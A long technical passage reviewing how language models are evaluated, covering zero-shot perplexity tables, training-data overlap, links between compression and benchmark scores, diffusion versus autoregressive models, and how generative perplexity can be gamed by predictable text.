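| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a zero-shot table supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts this corpus better than a rival does | Scores for the same tokens, with any bound on the winner's side | Yes |
| It loses less than the rival when the domain changes | In-domain scores in the same unit, and rivals that are about equally good in-domain | Only together with an in-domain table, and rarely even then |
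| It will do well on corpora nobody has tested | Many different corpora, none of them in the training data | No |
| It has learned something transferable | Experiments that change the training data and measure the effect on other text | No |

Radford and colleagues wrote that their models "transfer well across domains and datasets", and Arriola and colleagues present their seven-corpus table as a test of generalisation to unseen datasets. Both tables support the claim in the first row. The GPT-2 comparison is a little stronger, because most of the earlier results came from models trained on the benchmarks themselves, and those models are harder to beat on their own benchmarks than models trained on other data.

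### Is 25 on WikiText better than 81 on Penn Treebank?

Arriola and colleagues' autoregressive model has a perplexity of 25.32 on WikiText and 81.07 on Penn Treebank, a difference of 1.16 nats per token. This difference alone does not show that the model fits Wikipedia better than the *Wall Street Journal*, because each score combines the entropy of the corpus with the model's divergence from it, and only the divergence measures fit.

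The entropy of the text is unknown, but it can be no higher than the cross-entropy of the best known model. A model's divergence is therefore at least the gap between its cross-entropy and that model's. In the GPT-2 report, the smallest GPT-2 has a perplexity of 65.85 per word on Penn Treebank and the largest 35.76, so the smallest one's divergence is at least ln(65.85/35.76) = 0.61 nats per word. The same calculation gives at least 0.76 nats on WikiText-103 and 0.47 on WikiText-2, which both consist of Wikipedia articles. These figures don't show that the smallest GPT-2 fits Wikipedia better than Penn Treebank, even though its perplexity is much lower on Wikipedia.

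Specialised models also had higher perplexity on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-103. The best results before GPT-2 were 46.54 and 18.3 respectively. Part of that difference comes from Penn Treebank's small training set, which has only about a million words.

*Paloma* estimates how difficult each kind of text is by taking the median score of several models. This works best when the models have trained on different corpora, as the *Paloma* models have. The models in the seven-corpus tables have all trained on OpenWebText. Nearly all of them have their highest perplexity on Penn Treebank, but that could be because none of them has seen text like it, rather than because the text is difficult.

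### Which model loses less when the domain changes?

The entropy of the text cancels when we compare how much two models' losses rise between the same two corpora. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats per token, from OpenWebText to each of the seven corpora. For the masked diffusion model MDLM, it uses the exact perplexities that Turok and colleagues computed. On OpenWebText, MDLM's perplexity is 21.86, compared with 17.54 for the autoregressive model.

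| Corpus | Rise, autoregressive | Rise, MDLM | MDLM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1.53 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| WikiText | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| LM1B | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| AG News | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| LAMBADA | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| PubMed | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| ArXiv | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

MDLM degrades less on all seven corpora, including the four where its perplexity is higher. This is not strong evidence by itself that masked diffusion generalises better, because a model can also degrade less by being worse to begin with. A model that assigned equal probability to every token would not degrade at all when the domain changed, but it would be useless. MDLM's in-domain loss is 0.22 nats higher, so some of its advantage may come from its worse starting point.

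A fair test would compare models that are equally good in-domain. One way is to train autoregressive models of several sizes, plot each one's zero-shot loss against its in-domain loss, and see whether the diffusion models fall below the resulting line. Neither Arriola and colleagues nor Turok and colleagues do this.

A weaker model doesn't always lose less on other corpora, though. Zekri and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on OpenWebText and got an in-domain perplexity of 20.49, which is 0.16 nats per token worse than the 17.54 of Arriola and colleagues' model. On the seven other corpora, it is 0.38 to 0.70 nats worse. On LM1B, for instance, it scores 81.29 instead of 51.14. The in-domain gap seems too small to explain the larger gaps on the other corpora, so the two teams may also have prepared the test files differently.

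Zekri and colleagues suggest that adding noise by swapping tokens for related ones "may provide a clear generalization advantage", but this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Their evidence is the zero-shot table, where the model trained this way beats their own autoregressive model on all seven corpora. Against Arriola and colleagues' autoregressive model, its lead on LM1B would shrink from 0.57 to 0.10 nats, and it would be behind on WikiText, with a perplexity of 34.56 against 25.32.

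Even with the paper's own baseline, the table doesn't show that the model degrades less than the baseline when the domain changes. The model's lead is 0.99 nats in-domain, but 0.22 on WikiText, 0.57 on LM1B, 0.67 on LAMBADA, 0.83 on AG News and 0.92 on PubMed. The lead on ArXiv is the same as in-domain, and on Penn Treebank it is slightly larger.

The in-domain and zero-shot scores may also not measure the same thing. On OpenWebText, the masked version of the method scores 8.98, against 31.03 for an ordinary masked diffusion model that the team retrained. That is a lead of 1.24 nats, but on LM1B the two models score 92.51 and 92.58. A lead that large shouldn't vanish on another corpus. One possible explanation is that the in-domain score leaves out the term for the noised copy of the text. For masked text, the remaining formula averages the penalties without the factor 1/t. If an ordinary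 model's loss per hidden token rises in a straight line from 1.0 nat to 5.87 as more of the text is hidden, its proper perplexity bound is 31, but the formula without the factor gives about 8.4.

### The two scores on LM1B

LM1B appears twice in Arriola and colleagues' results. The autoregressive model trained on it scores 22.83, and the one trained on OpenWebText scores 51.14. The difference is 0.81 nats per token, and it looks like the price of training on the wrong domain. However, almost everything else changed as well:

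| | Trained on LM1B | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 22.83 | 51.14 |
| Training text | LM1B | OpenWebText |
| Tokenizer | BERT, about 30,000 entries | GPT-2, about 50,000 entries |
| Capital letters | Removed | Kept |
| Window | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Training budget as listed | 65 billion tokens | 524 billion tokens |

These changes affect the difference in opposite directions. Removing capitals makes the text easier, which lowers the 22.83 and makes the domain shift look larger than it is. The LM1B files also make the shift look larger because they have spaces around punctuation, which GPT-2's tokenizer turns into token sequences that are rare in web text. BERT's tokenizer splits off punctuation anyway, so the spaces don't affect it. The longer windows make the shift look smaller because they cut fewer sentences in two. If each cut adds 5 nats, going from 128 to 1,024 tokens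 lowers the zero-shot loss by about 0.03 nats per token. The larger training budget probably lowers it too.

The two scores therefore don't show how much of the 0.81 nats comes from the domain shift. The missing experiment is to train the autoregressive model on LM1B with GPT-2's tokenizer, keeping the capitals, and score it and the OpenWebText model on the same tokens. At 65 billion training tokens, this would take about an eighth of the listed OpenWebText budget.

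### How much test text is in the training data?

A corpus is only "unseen" if its text is missing from the training data. Radford and colleagues checked this for WebText, the collection on which they trained GPT-2. They lower-cased the text and removed punctuation, so that formatting wouldn't hide a match, and stored every run of eight words in a Bloom filter. This is a compact table that never misses a stored string and very rarely reports one that isn't there. They then counted how many of the eight-word runs in each test set also occur in WebText, and in the benchmark's own training split:

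| Test set | Found in WebText | Found in the benchmark's own training split |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| LM1B | 3.75% | 13.19% |

In three of the four cases, the test set overlaps more with its own training split than with WebText. Overlap therefore improves in-domain scores at least as much as zero-shot ones. A model trained on other text is at a disadvantage on LM1B partly because it has not seen the training sentences that recur in the test set.

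Many of the matches are common phrases that any model would predict well, so they have little effect on perplexity. When Radford and colleagues dropped every LAMBADA example with any overlap, the largest model's perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7. If we pessimistically assume that a model has memorised all of the matching 2.42% of WikiText-103, with a loss of only 0.5 nats per token on that text, a perplexity of 25.32 would correspond to about 27.1 on the rest. The difference is 0.07 nats per token, about a third of the gap between MDLM and the autoregressive model on WikiText.

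These figures are for WebText, but the small diffusion models train on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of it. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from WebText because so many test sets come from Wikipedia. They also found that their training text contained *The Jungle Book*, a test book in a benchmark built from children's books, so they reported validation results for that benchmark instead. Pynadath and colleagues describe OpenWebText as following the same recipe of collecting pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. That recipe does not itself remove Wikipedia, and even a perfect filter on web addresses would leave pages that quote or copy a Wikipedia article. News is even harder to exclude because Reddit users share a lot of it, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were among WebText's largest sources. Neither Arriola and colleagues nor Turok and colleagues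 report an overlap check for the seven corpora.

Age offers some protection. The Penn Treebank articles date from 1989, long before Reddit existed, which fits with the low overlap of 0.88%.

The problem is worse for large models. Turok and colleagues report that Llama3-8B has a zero-shot perplexity of 7.94 on WikiText and 41.29 on AG News. The original Llama's training data included Wikipedia. If Llama 3's did too, the 7.94 is closer to an in-domain score, and perhaps to a score on training text.

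Exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations, and it can fail on small changes in format. For example, the Penn Treebank files have the letter N in place of each number, so searching ordinary web text for their sentences would miss any passage that contains a number. Comparing texts by meaning would catch more, but it would take too much computation over trillions of tokens. Loss is a poor way to detect whether a model was trained on a text, because memorisation tends to be concentrated in a few passages, and a model often does no better on average on its training data than on new text.

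### Seven corpora, four kinds of text

The seven corpora cover four kinds of text (news, science, Wikipedia and fiction), so they are not seven independent tests. LM1B, AG News and Penn Treebank all consist of news. PubMed and ArXiv are the two halves of one dataset, *Scientific Papers*, and were prepared in the same way.

The autoregressive model leads MDLM 4–3 when counted by dataset, but they tie 2–2 when counted by type of text, because the autoregressive model wins on news and Wikipedia and loses on science and fiction. The score by dataset also depends on which datasets are chosen. If the same pattern held, adding two more news collections would extend the autoregressive model's lead to 6–3, while adding two more collections of papers would put it behind, 4–5.

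Results on a few corpora can't support a claim about untested ones, even when they all favour the same model. If two models were equally good overall and each corpus were a coin toss, a given model would win all seven independent comparisons one time in 128. With four independent comparisons, one for each kind of text, it would win them all one time in 16. The corpora also aren't a random sample of the kinds of text people write. Most of them come from the GPT-2 report, which used them because scores for earlier models had already been published on them.

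### Why does the autoregressive model lose on three corpora?

The autoregressive model beats MDLM in-domain but loses to it on LAMBADA, PubMed and ArXiv. This pattern appears to be real. Zekri and colleagues trained their own autoregressive, masked and uniform-state models, and both diffusion models beat the autoregressive one on these three corpora and no others. The pattern also remains under exact scoring.

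None of these papers explains why diffusion models win on three of the corpora. Arriola and colleagues note that their block diffusion model beats the autoregressive one on PubMed, but don't say why. Turok and colleagues calculate how much of the diffusion models' deficit disappears with exact scoring, but only for the four corpora where there is a deficit. Zekri and colleagues credit the noise that swaps in related words, but that can't explain why plain masking and random replacement win on the same three corpora.

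Letter case is one possible explanation for why MDLM's advantage varies across corpora. The versions of PubMed, ArXiv and Penn Treebank that researchers use are lower-case. In the table of rising losses, MDLM's advantage is 0.14 nats or more on these three and on LAMBADA, and at most 0.08 on the three corpora with ordinary capitals. Masked models might adapt better to oddly formatted text. But LAMBADA circulates in both lower-case and capitalised versions, and it is unclear from the papers which one was scored. Zekri and colleagues' results also fit this explanation less well, because their masked model has its smallest relative advantage on Penn Treebank. The explanation could be tested without any training by lower-casing WikiText, scoring both models on it again, and checking whether the gap between them changes.

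Another possibility is that the autoregressive model has adapted too closely to OpenWebText. It trains on the same passages in the same order on every pass, while a masked model has different words hidden each time, which makes passages harder to memorise. If so, the autoregressive model's perplexity on LAMBADA should stop falling, or start to rise, while its score on OpenWebText still improves. Anyone with the saved checkpoints could test this. *Paloma* found something similar in autoregressive models trained only on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Their perplexity on some kinds of text did not improve consistently during training.

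The diffusion models' better score may come from the placeholders that replace citations and formulas in the scientific papers, which recur thousands of times. *Paloma* reports that about 5% of the vocabulary accounts for roughly half of the total loss in a typical evaluation, so a small group of frequent tokens could decide a close comparison. Breaking the loss down by token would show whether the diffusion models are better at predicting biomedical prose or placeholders. Only better prediction of the prose would suggest that they handle an unfamiliar subject better.

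### Text written after the training data ends

Language changes, and models trained on news predict articles less well the longer after the training data they were written. New names and events account for much of the decline. The seven corpora can't be used to measure this, because the most recent of them, the dataset of scientific papers, was released in 2018, a year before OpenWebText. Penn Treebank tests the opposite case, with text about three decades older than OpenWebText.

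Newer text would also remove most of the overlap, because a model can't have trained on an article that didn't exist yet. Some overlap would remain, since new articles quote old ones. Radford and colleagues' training collection has no links from after December 2017, so almost anything first published in 2018 or later would work for GPT-2. Several years of suitable text now exist for the small OpenWebText models. Two papers from 2026, one by Turok and colleagues and one by Zekri and colleagues, still use the seven old corpora.

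Measuring the effect of time takes more than one new corpus, because news from one year may simply be harder to predict than news from another. Suppose model A's training data ends in 2019 and model B's in 2021, and an evaluator scores both on articles from the same newspaper:

| | Articles from 2018 | Articles from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (data to 2019) | 3.00 nats | 3.25 nats |
| Model B (data to 2021) | 3.05 nats | 3.10 nats |

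In this invented example, A's loss rises by 0.25 nats and B's by 0.05. B trained on text from both periods, so its 0.05 is an estimate of how much harder the 2020 articles are. The other 0.20 comes from A not having trained on text from that period. A's rise alone would overstate the effect of time. The calculation works only if neither model has memorised the test articles, so the evaluator would have to remove them from B's training data.

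### Scoring hundreds of domains

*Paloma* is the most systematic attempt among these works to fix such problems. It divides 16 sources into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit communities, programming languages and academic fields. The evaluation text contains about 124 million tokens, with roughly 100,000 per domain in each split, whatever the domain's share of the web. Small domains therefore count as much as large ones, and the noise in each score is similar.

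Its developers also trained six autoregressive models on six different corpora, each with a billion parameters, the same tokenizer and about 150 billion training tokens. Before training, they searched each corpus for paragraphs from the evaluation text, again with a Bloom filter, and removed every document that contained one. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words because short strings match by accident. They didn't clean the code data, whose short lines often repeat. The developers of The Pile removed duplicates from only 2 of its 22 datasets before splitting them.

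This design addresses the fourth claim more directly than a zero-shot table can, because only the training corpus differs between the models. Models trained only on Common Crawl text did badly on some domains and normally on others, with no clear relation to how hard the domains were. The gaps between models whose data also included books, papers and code stayed steady throughout training. The model trained on The Pile did far better than the usual trend on academic papers and code, which suggests that it benefited from training on those kinds of text. A low perplexity on scientific papers may therefore reflect the training data more than any general ability to handle new subjects.

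The most extreme case is a model trained on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. It had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of ArXiv papers and 14 on another collection of academic papers. Both contain scientific writing, but the first is full of LaTeX, the code that produces formulas. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would score about 50,000, so on average the model gave the correct tokens less probability than that guess would. For perplexity, scientific text clearly isn't a single domain, and the ArXiv column in the seven-corpus tables represents only one way of preparing it, with the formulas taken out.

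A perplexity as high as 391,171 also distorts an average. It comes from a collection of seven domains. If the other six each had a perplexity of 14, the mean perplexity would be about 55,900, while averaging nats per token and then exponentiating would give about 60. *Paloma* reports the mean of the perplexities, so a single bad domain can determine a model's place in the ranking.

Some of the objections to the seven corpora apply here too. Academic papers occur in several of the 16 sources, so the 546 domains overlap, and exact matching misses reworded copies. Text length also affects perplexity. Short posts from the social network Gab have high perplexities and long threads from the forum 4chan have low ones, mostly because a long thread gives the model more context. The benchmark doesn't sort text by date, although its developers point out that collecting newer text takes much less work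 than writing new tasks.

*Paloma* scores each document separately and doesn't join short ones, so a masked diffusion model would have to work with padded windows, where the visible padding reveals the document's length. An evaluator could avoid this by hiding the padding from the network or by cutting each window to the length of its document. The OpenWebText models could then be compared on hundreds of domains without retraining, although the evaluator would still need to search their training data for the evaluation text.

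## Does lower perplexity mean a more capable model or better text?

When models differ widely in perplexity, those with lower perplexity nearly always do better on benchmarks. The relationship is weaker among models with similar perplexities and between different kinds of model. A model with low test perplexity may still write badly or fail to use distant context.

### Why do developers rely on perplexity?

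Developers can't afford to train many large models to find the best design, so they train small ones and extrapolate with a scaling law. This is a formula that predicts loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a common form:

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The Greek letters are constants that the developers fit to their small runs. The first, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated ε at 1.35 nats, a perplexity of 3.9. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 1.6 nats (perplexities of 2.7 to 5.0). It is wide partly because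 the estimate is a long extrapolation. By the same formula, their largest model would still have a loss of about 2.0 nats with unlimited text.

Benchmark scores are much harder to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On the others, scores may jump suddenly, get worse as models grow, or fall and then recover.

Accuracy on a single task can also vary considerably between checkpoints, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found with three models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Bits per byte on the same tasks gave smoother curves, and where these had a clear minimum, it was near the batch size with the lowest validation loss. This agreement is partly to be expected, because both measures are based on the likelihood a model assigns to text.

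### Do benchmark scores follow compression?

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, because a coding scheme can give short codes to tokens to which the model gives high probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They scored 31 public models, from 1.3 billion parameters upwards, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured each model's bits per character (like bits per byte, but per character) on web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They used recent text so that few models could have trained on it, and gave every model the same 1,900-token window.

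The correlation between average benchmark score and average bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Most single benchmarks followed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.95 for the trivia test TriviaQA, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short description. The correlation was −0.9 or stronger on all three coding benchmarks. The coding results matter most because they are scored on whether the model writes a working program, rather than on likelihood.

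A correlation this strong can still leave close comparisons undecided. The benchmark averages deviated from the fitted line by 3.1 points (root mean square). If two models' errors are independent, the difference between those errors has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. So if compression predicts a 4-point lead for one model, the other would still score higher about 18% of the time.

The high correlation also depends on how much the models differ. A correlation of −0.93 with a scatter of 3.1 points implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. If the predicted scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same scatter would give a correlation of about −0.54. Papers that compare small models trained on OpenWebText usually cover a similarly narrow range.

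Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they showed signs of having trained on the benchmark questions. These models scored higher than their compression predicted. The exclusion was reasonable, but it means the −0.93 describes models that have not trained on the test.

How well compression predicts a model's ability also depends on the text. Compression of web pages predicted mathematics scores much less accurately than compression of mathematics papers did, and compression of code predicted general knowledge poorly. Perplexity on OpenWebText therefore may not be a good measure of a model's ability to do arithmetic.

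Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used this dependence to choose training text in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*. They measured the losses of 90 models from a public leaderboard on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they calculated how strongly the models' losses correlated with their benchmark scores, and they kept the text with the strongest correlations. In training runs with 160-million-parameter models, this selection beat an established method, DSIR, on all eight benchmarks and matched the best selector from another project, a hand-built classifier. The method can work only because losses on some texts predict benchmark scores much better than losses on others, so a perplexity averaged over a mixed corpus combines informative and uninformative text.

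Huang and colleagues call the straight-line relationship a "universal principle", but a later paper, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), finds a logarithmic relationship between coding ability and bits per character. Under a logarithmic curve, reducing bits per character from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the score more than twice as much as reducing it from 0.6 to 0.5. Both shapes rank models in the same order, but they predict different gains in score for the same reduction in bits per character.

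### Do models with the same perplexity have the same abilities?

Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, and call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They rely on *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which studied how loss on the training corpus relates to loss on other tasks. The training data determined this relationship. Changing the model size, training settings or tokenizer generally had little effect, as did replacing a Transformer such as Llama with Mamba, a very different kind of network. Qin and colleagues also provide some support. They lowered validation loss by repeating or paraphrasing a fixed set of training text, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks.

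*LLMs on the Line* relates one loss to another, so it does not show whether models with equal loss perform equally well after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests this with five groups of models. The models in each group differed mainly in the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. After fine-tuning the models on step-by-step reasoning, the researchers compared each model's accuracy with its validation loss before fine-tuning.

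Lower loss tended to go with higher accuracy in all five groups. But in three groups, some models with lower loss did worse after fine-tuning, and in three groups, models with similar loss ended up with different accuracy. The weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss wasn't always the best choice for the finished model.

These results don't necessarily contradict *LLMs on the Line*, because fine-tuning also depends on how easily a network learns new things, which its perplexity doesn't measure. Developers who plan to fine-tune a model would benefit from testing a few candidates with similar losses instead of picking the one with the lowest loss.

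### Four models with 1.7 billion parameters

The best-known claim that perplexity misleads comes from Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, who trained four kinds of model on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. The four were an autoregressive model, the masked diffusion model MDLM, the uniform-state model Duo, and Eso-LM, the diffusion model with a more restricted network. They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks without fine-tuning, then fine-tuned them on 385,000 worked examples and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

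| Model | Compute needed to match the autoregressive loss | Average of six multiple-choice tests | GSM8K, as reported | GSM8K, best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1× | 56.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| MDLM | 14× | 46.9% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Duo | 23× | 47.1% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Eso-LM | 32× | 41.1% | 33.4% | 33.4% |

The compute figures come from a separate scaling study with smaller models. The paper doesn't report validation perplexities for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, so the statement that Duo has worse perplexity is based on the scaling study.

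Perplexity predicted much of this correctly. Eso-LM has the worst bound and comes last on both kinds of test, and the autoregressive model leads on all six multiple-choice benchmarks. Duo and MDLM are nearly tied on those benchmarks. Duo has the higher printed score on four of the six, although the text lists MDLM as the leader on one of those four, the science test ARC-Easy. The exception is Duo's result on GSM8K, which the scaling study would have predicted to be well behind the autoregressive model's.

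Duo's 2.9-point lead over the autoregressive model amounts to only 38 of the test's 1,319 problems. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Comparing the models problem by problem would give a more precise answer.

The fine-tuning settings cause variation of the same size or larger. The autoregressive model scored between 50.7% and 62.9% over six combinations of learning rates. Its best result came at the lowest peak rate searched, so an even lower rate might have done better. Duo's best result came from the middle of the range. MDLM reached 61.7% with one combination, 1.2 points below the autoregressive model's best, although the main results list it at 58.8%. Eso-LM's 33.4% comes from a single combination.

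Duo's true perplexity may not be worse than MDLM's. In the scaling study, Duo needs 1.6 times as much compute as MDLM to reach the same loss. Because loss falls slowly with compute, Duo's loss is higher by only about 3%, or 0.09 nats per token. Both models' losses are bounds on the true loss, and bounds can be loose by different amounts for different kinds of diffusion. Ivanov and colleagues measured a gap larger than 0.09 nats between the bound and the true loss in a block diffusion model. Duo's loss is about half a nat higher than the autoregressive model's, which is probably too much for a loose bound alone to explain.

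von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, provide a second test with masked and uniform-state models of 3 billion parameters. The masked model's bound was 1.7% better. It also averaged 47.9% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, against 46.6% for the uniform-state model. On GSM8K, the uniform-state model led with 2.05% to 1.67%, which is 27 correct answers to 22. The researchers didn't fine-tune these models and their training text had no dedicated mathematics, so both models failed the test and the five extra answers carry almost no weight.

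This result comes from one task at one scale, so it can't establish that uniform-state models reason better. It does show that a model with much worse likelihood needn't perform worse after fine-tuning, at least on a task with many worked examples. A stronger test would fine-tune the same four models on several unrelated tasks, with several seeds and an equally thorough search of settings for each.

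Perplexity also doesn't measure generation speed. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues measured how fast each model could generate text of a given quality. The autoregressive model gave the best quality but was the slowest. Duo was the best choice between 200 and 400 tokens per second and above 600, and Eso-LM was the best between 400 and 600. Someone who needs fast output might choose Duo or Eso-LM, the two models with the worst bounds.

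### Tokens that depend on distant text

In most documents, a few sentences of context are enough to predict nearly every token. A few tokens, such as a name or number last mentioned many pages earlier, require longer context, but they barely affect perplexity, which averages over all tokens.

Suppose that a document has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 can only be predicted from text thousands of tokens back. Model A finds that text and model B doesn't, but B is slightly better at everything else:

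| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 9,950 ordinary tokens | 2.50 nats | 2.47 nats |
| Loss on 50 long-distance tokens | 0.50 nats | 6.00 nats |
| Perplexity | 12.06 | 12.03 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, although anyone who asks about an earlier chapter would get much better answers from model A.

An evaluator can find the long-distance tokens by scoring the document twice, once with the full context and once with only the last 1,000 tokens, for example. Tokens whose loss drops sharply with the full context depend on distant text, and the evaluator can compare the models on those alone. The evaluator should use one separate model to select the tokens for every model being compared. If each model's own losses determined its selection, model B's set would omit the long-distance tokens that it fails to predict.

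Huang and colleagues' correlations don't cover long-context tasks, which they left for later work. Their benchmarks all fit into 2,048 tokens. The OpenWebText models have windows of 1,024 tokens, so their perplexities can't show how well they handle longer documents either.

### Multiple-choice scores are likelihoods too

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice. Evaluators often score them by calculating the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question and counting the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. Like perplexity, this score measures the model's likelihoods, but on a small, specialised text. Agreement between perplexity and multiple-choice scores is therefore weaker evidence about ability than agreement between perplexity and success at writing working code.

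This matters especially for masked diffusion models, because evaluators usually score their answers with the bound. Suppose the right answer has a true penalty of 20 nats and a wrong one has 21. If the bound is loose by 3 nats for the right answer and by 1 for the wrong one, the bounds are 23 and 22. The wrong answer then has the lower bound, so the evaluator marks the model wrong. The ranking would not change if the bound were equally loose for every answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

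Turok and colleagues measured the effect with LLaDA-8B on six benchmarks. They replaced the bound with the exact likelihood from DUEL, their method that replays a fixed unmasking rule:

| Benchmark | Bound | Exact, most confident first | Exact, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTual (dialogue) | 50.1% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 34.1% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 55.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |
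| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.8% | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 41.0% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| HellaSwag | 70.7% | 71.4% | 71.1% |
| Average | 54.3% | 56.8% | 58.5% |

Accuracy rises on every task, by 2.5 or 4.2 points on average and by as much as 9.7 on the LSAT reading test, without any change to the model. The evaluators kept only benchmarks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more. Shorter answers can be revealed in fewer orders, which limits how far off the bound can be, so the average gain would be smaller on a suite with many short answers.

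The gain also depends on the unmasking rule, and left-to-right unmasking did best on five of the six tasks. When comparing LLaDA-8B with an autoregressive model, it helps to check which of the three columns a paper used, since the choice can matter more than many differences between models.

### Does a model with lower test perplexity write better text?

Test perplexity is weak evidence of how good a model's generated text is. Pynadath and colleagues cite an older result that likelihood and sample quality can be nearly independent for long sequences.

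For example, suppose that for each text, a new model uses a good model with 1% probability and otherwise produces random tokens. The new model gives any text at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it, so the total loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over a window of 1,024 tokens, that is 0.0045 nats per token. A perplexity of 17.54 would rise to no more than 17.62, yet about 99 out of 100 generated texts would be gibberish. Conversely, a model that only recites its training documents generates text as good as its training data but gives new text zero probability, so its test perplexity is infinite.

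Nobody trains models like these, and in practice the two qualities do seem to go together. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, nine people compared passages from twelve trained models, all but one of them diffusion models, without knowing which model had written which. The autoregressive model ranked above MDLM, and MDLM above SEDD, which is also their order by test perplexity on OpenWebText. This is thin evidence, because the study had only 300 comparisons, or about 46 per source of text, and the passages were only 35 words long.

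### How can a model lower its generative perplexity?

Because judging generated text by hand is expensive, researchers often use generative perplexity instead, with a second model, usually GPT-2 Large, as the scorer. A model can get a low score by writing predictable text, whether or not the text is any good. Pynadath and colleagues split the score into two parts:

generative perplexity = exp(KL(Q‖R) + H(Q))

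Q is the distribution of the texts the model writes, R is the scoring model, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q per token, or how varied the model's output is. H(Q) depends on the model under test, whereas the entropy term in test perplexity is the same for every model. If H(Q) falls by 0.3 nats per token while the divergence of Q from R stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%.

The entropy of generated text is easy to change, because the person generating it chooses the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Pynadath and colleagues compared the diffusion models MDLM, Duo and CANDI at three sets of slightly different temperatures and got three different rankings. The output did not look obviously wrong at any of these settings.

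Researchers often report unigram entropy as a safeguard. It measures how varied the tokens within a text are, and so catches a model that repeats the same few words. But *Hacking Generative Perplexity* describes a generator that passes this check without any training. It lists the 400 most common tokens of the corpus in order and repeats the list until the text is long enough:

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
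|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| The 400-token list | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 5.43 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 |

The list has lower generative perplexity than all three trained models and the highest entropy in the table, even though it produces the same meaningless text every time. GPT-2 Large predicts this text easily because it can copy from earlier repetitions.

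Averaging entropy can also hide defects in the texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) describes a mixture of 512 texts, some repetitive and others stitched together from random pieces. The repetitive texts have lower entropy than real text and the stitched ones have higher entropy, so the average moved by only 0.11%. Generative perplexity still improved by 25.3%, to 11.32, because the 205 repetitive texts scored 4.14.

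Pynadath and colleagues recommend generating text at many temperatures and plotting generative perplexity against entropy for each model. If one model's curve has lower perplexity at every entropy, that model is closer to the scorer whatever the temperature. This is much better than comparing single points, but it assumes that unigram entropy and the true entropy of the texts rank models in the same order. The 400-token list violates that assumption, because a text that never changes has zero true entropy, whatever its unigram entropy.

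### Which score agrees with a judge?

Turok and colleagues compared generative perplexity with exact test perplexity as ways to judge which unmasking rule makes a diffusion model write best. They tested three rules (left to right, greedy confidence and probability margin) on a block diffusion model with 110 million parameters and on LLaDA-8B. Each rule revealed one, two, four or eight tokens per step, which gave 12 pairwise comparisons per model.

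An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read about 500 pairs of texts for each comparison, without knowing which rule had produced which text, and chose the better one. The researchers counted a comparison as decided if the judge's preference was too strong to be chance. Seven were decided for each model:

| | 110-million-parameter model | LLaDA-8B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test perplexity (DUEL) | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
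| MAUVE, which compares generated text with real text | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 12 of 14 |
| Generative perplexity | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 14 |

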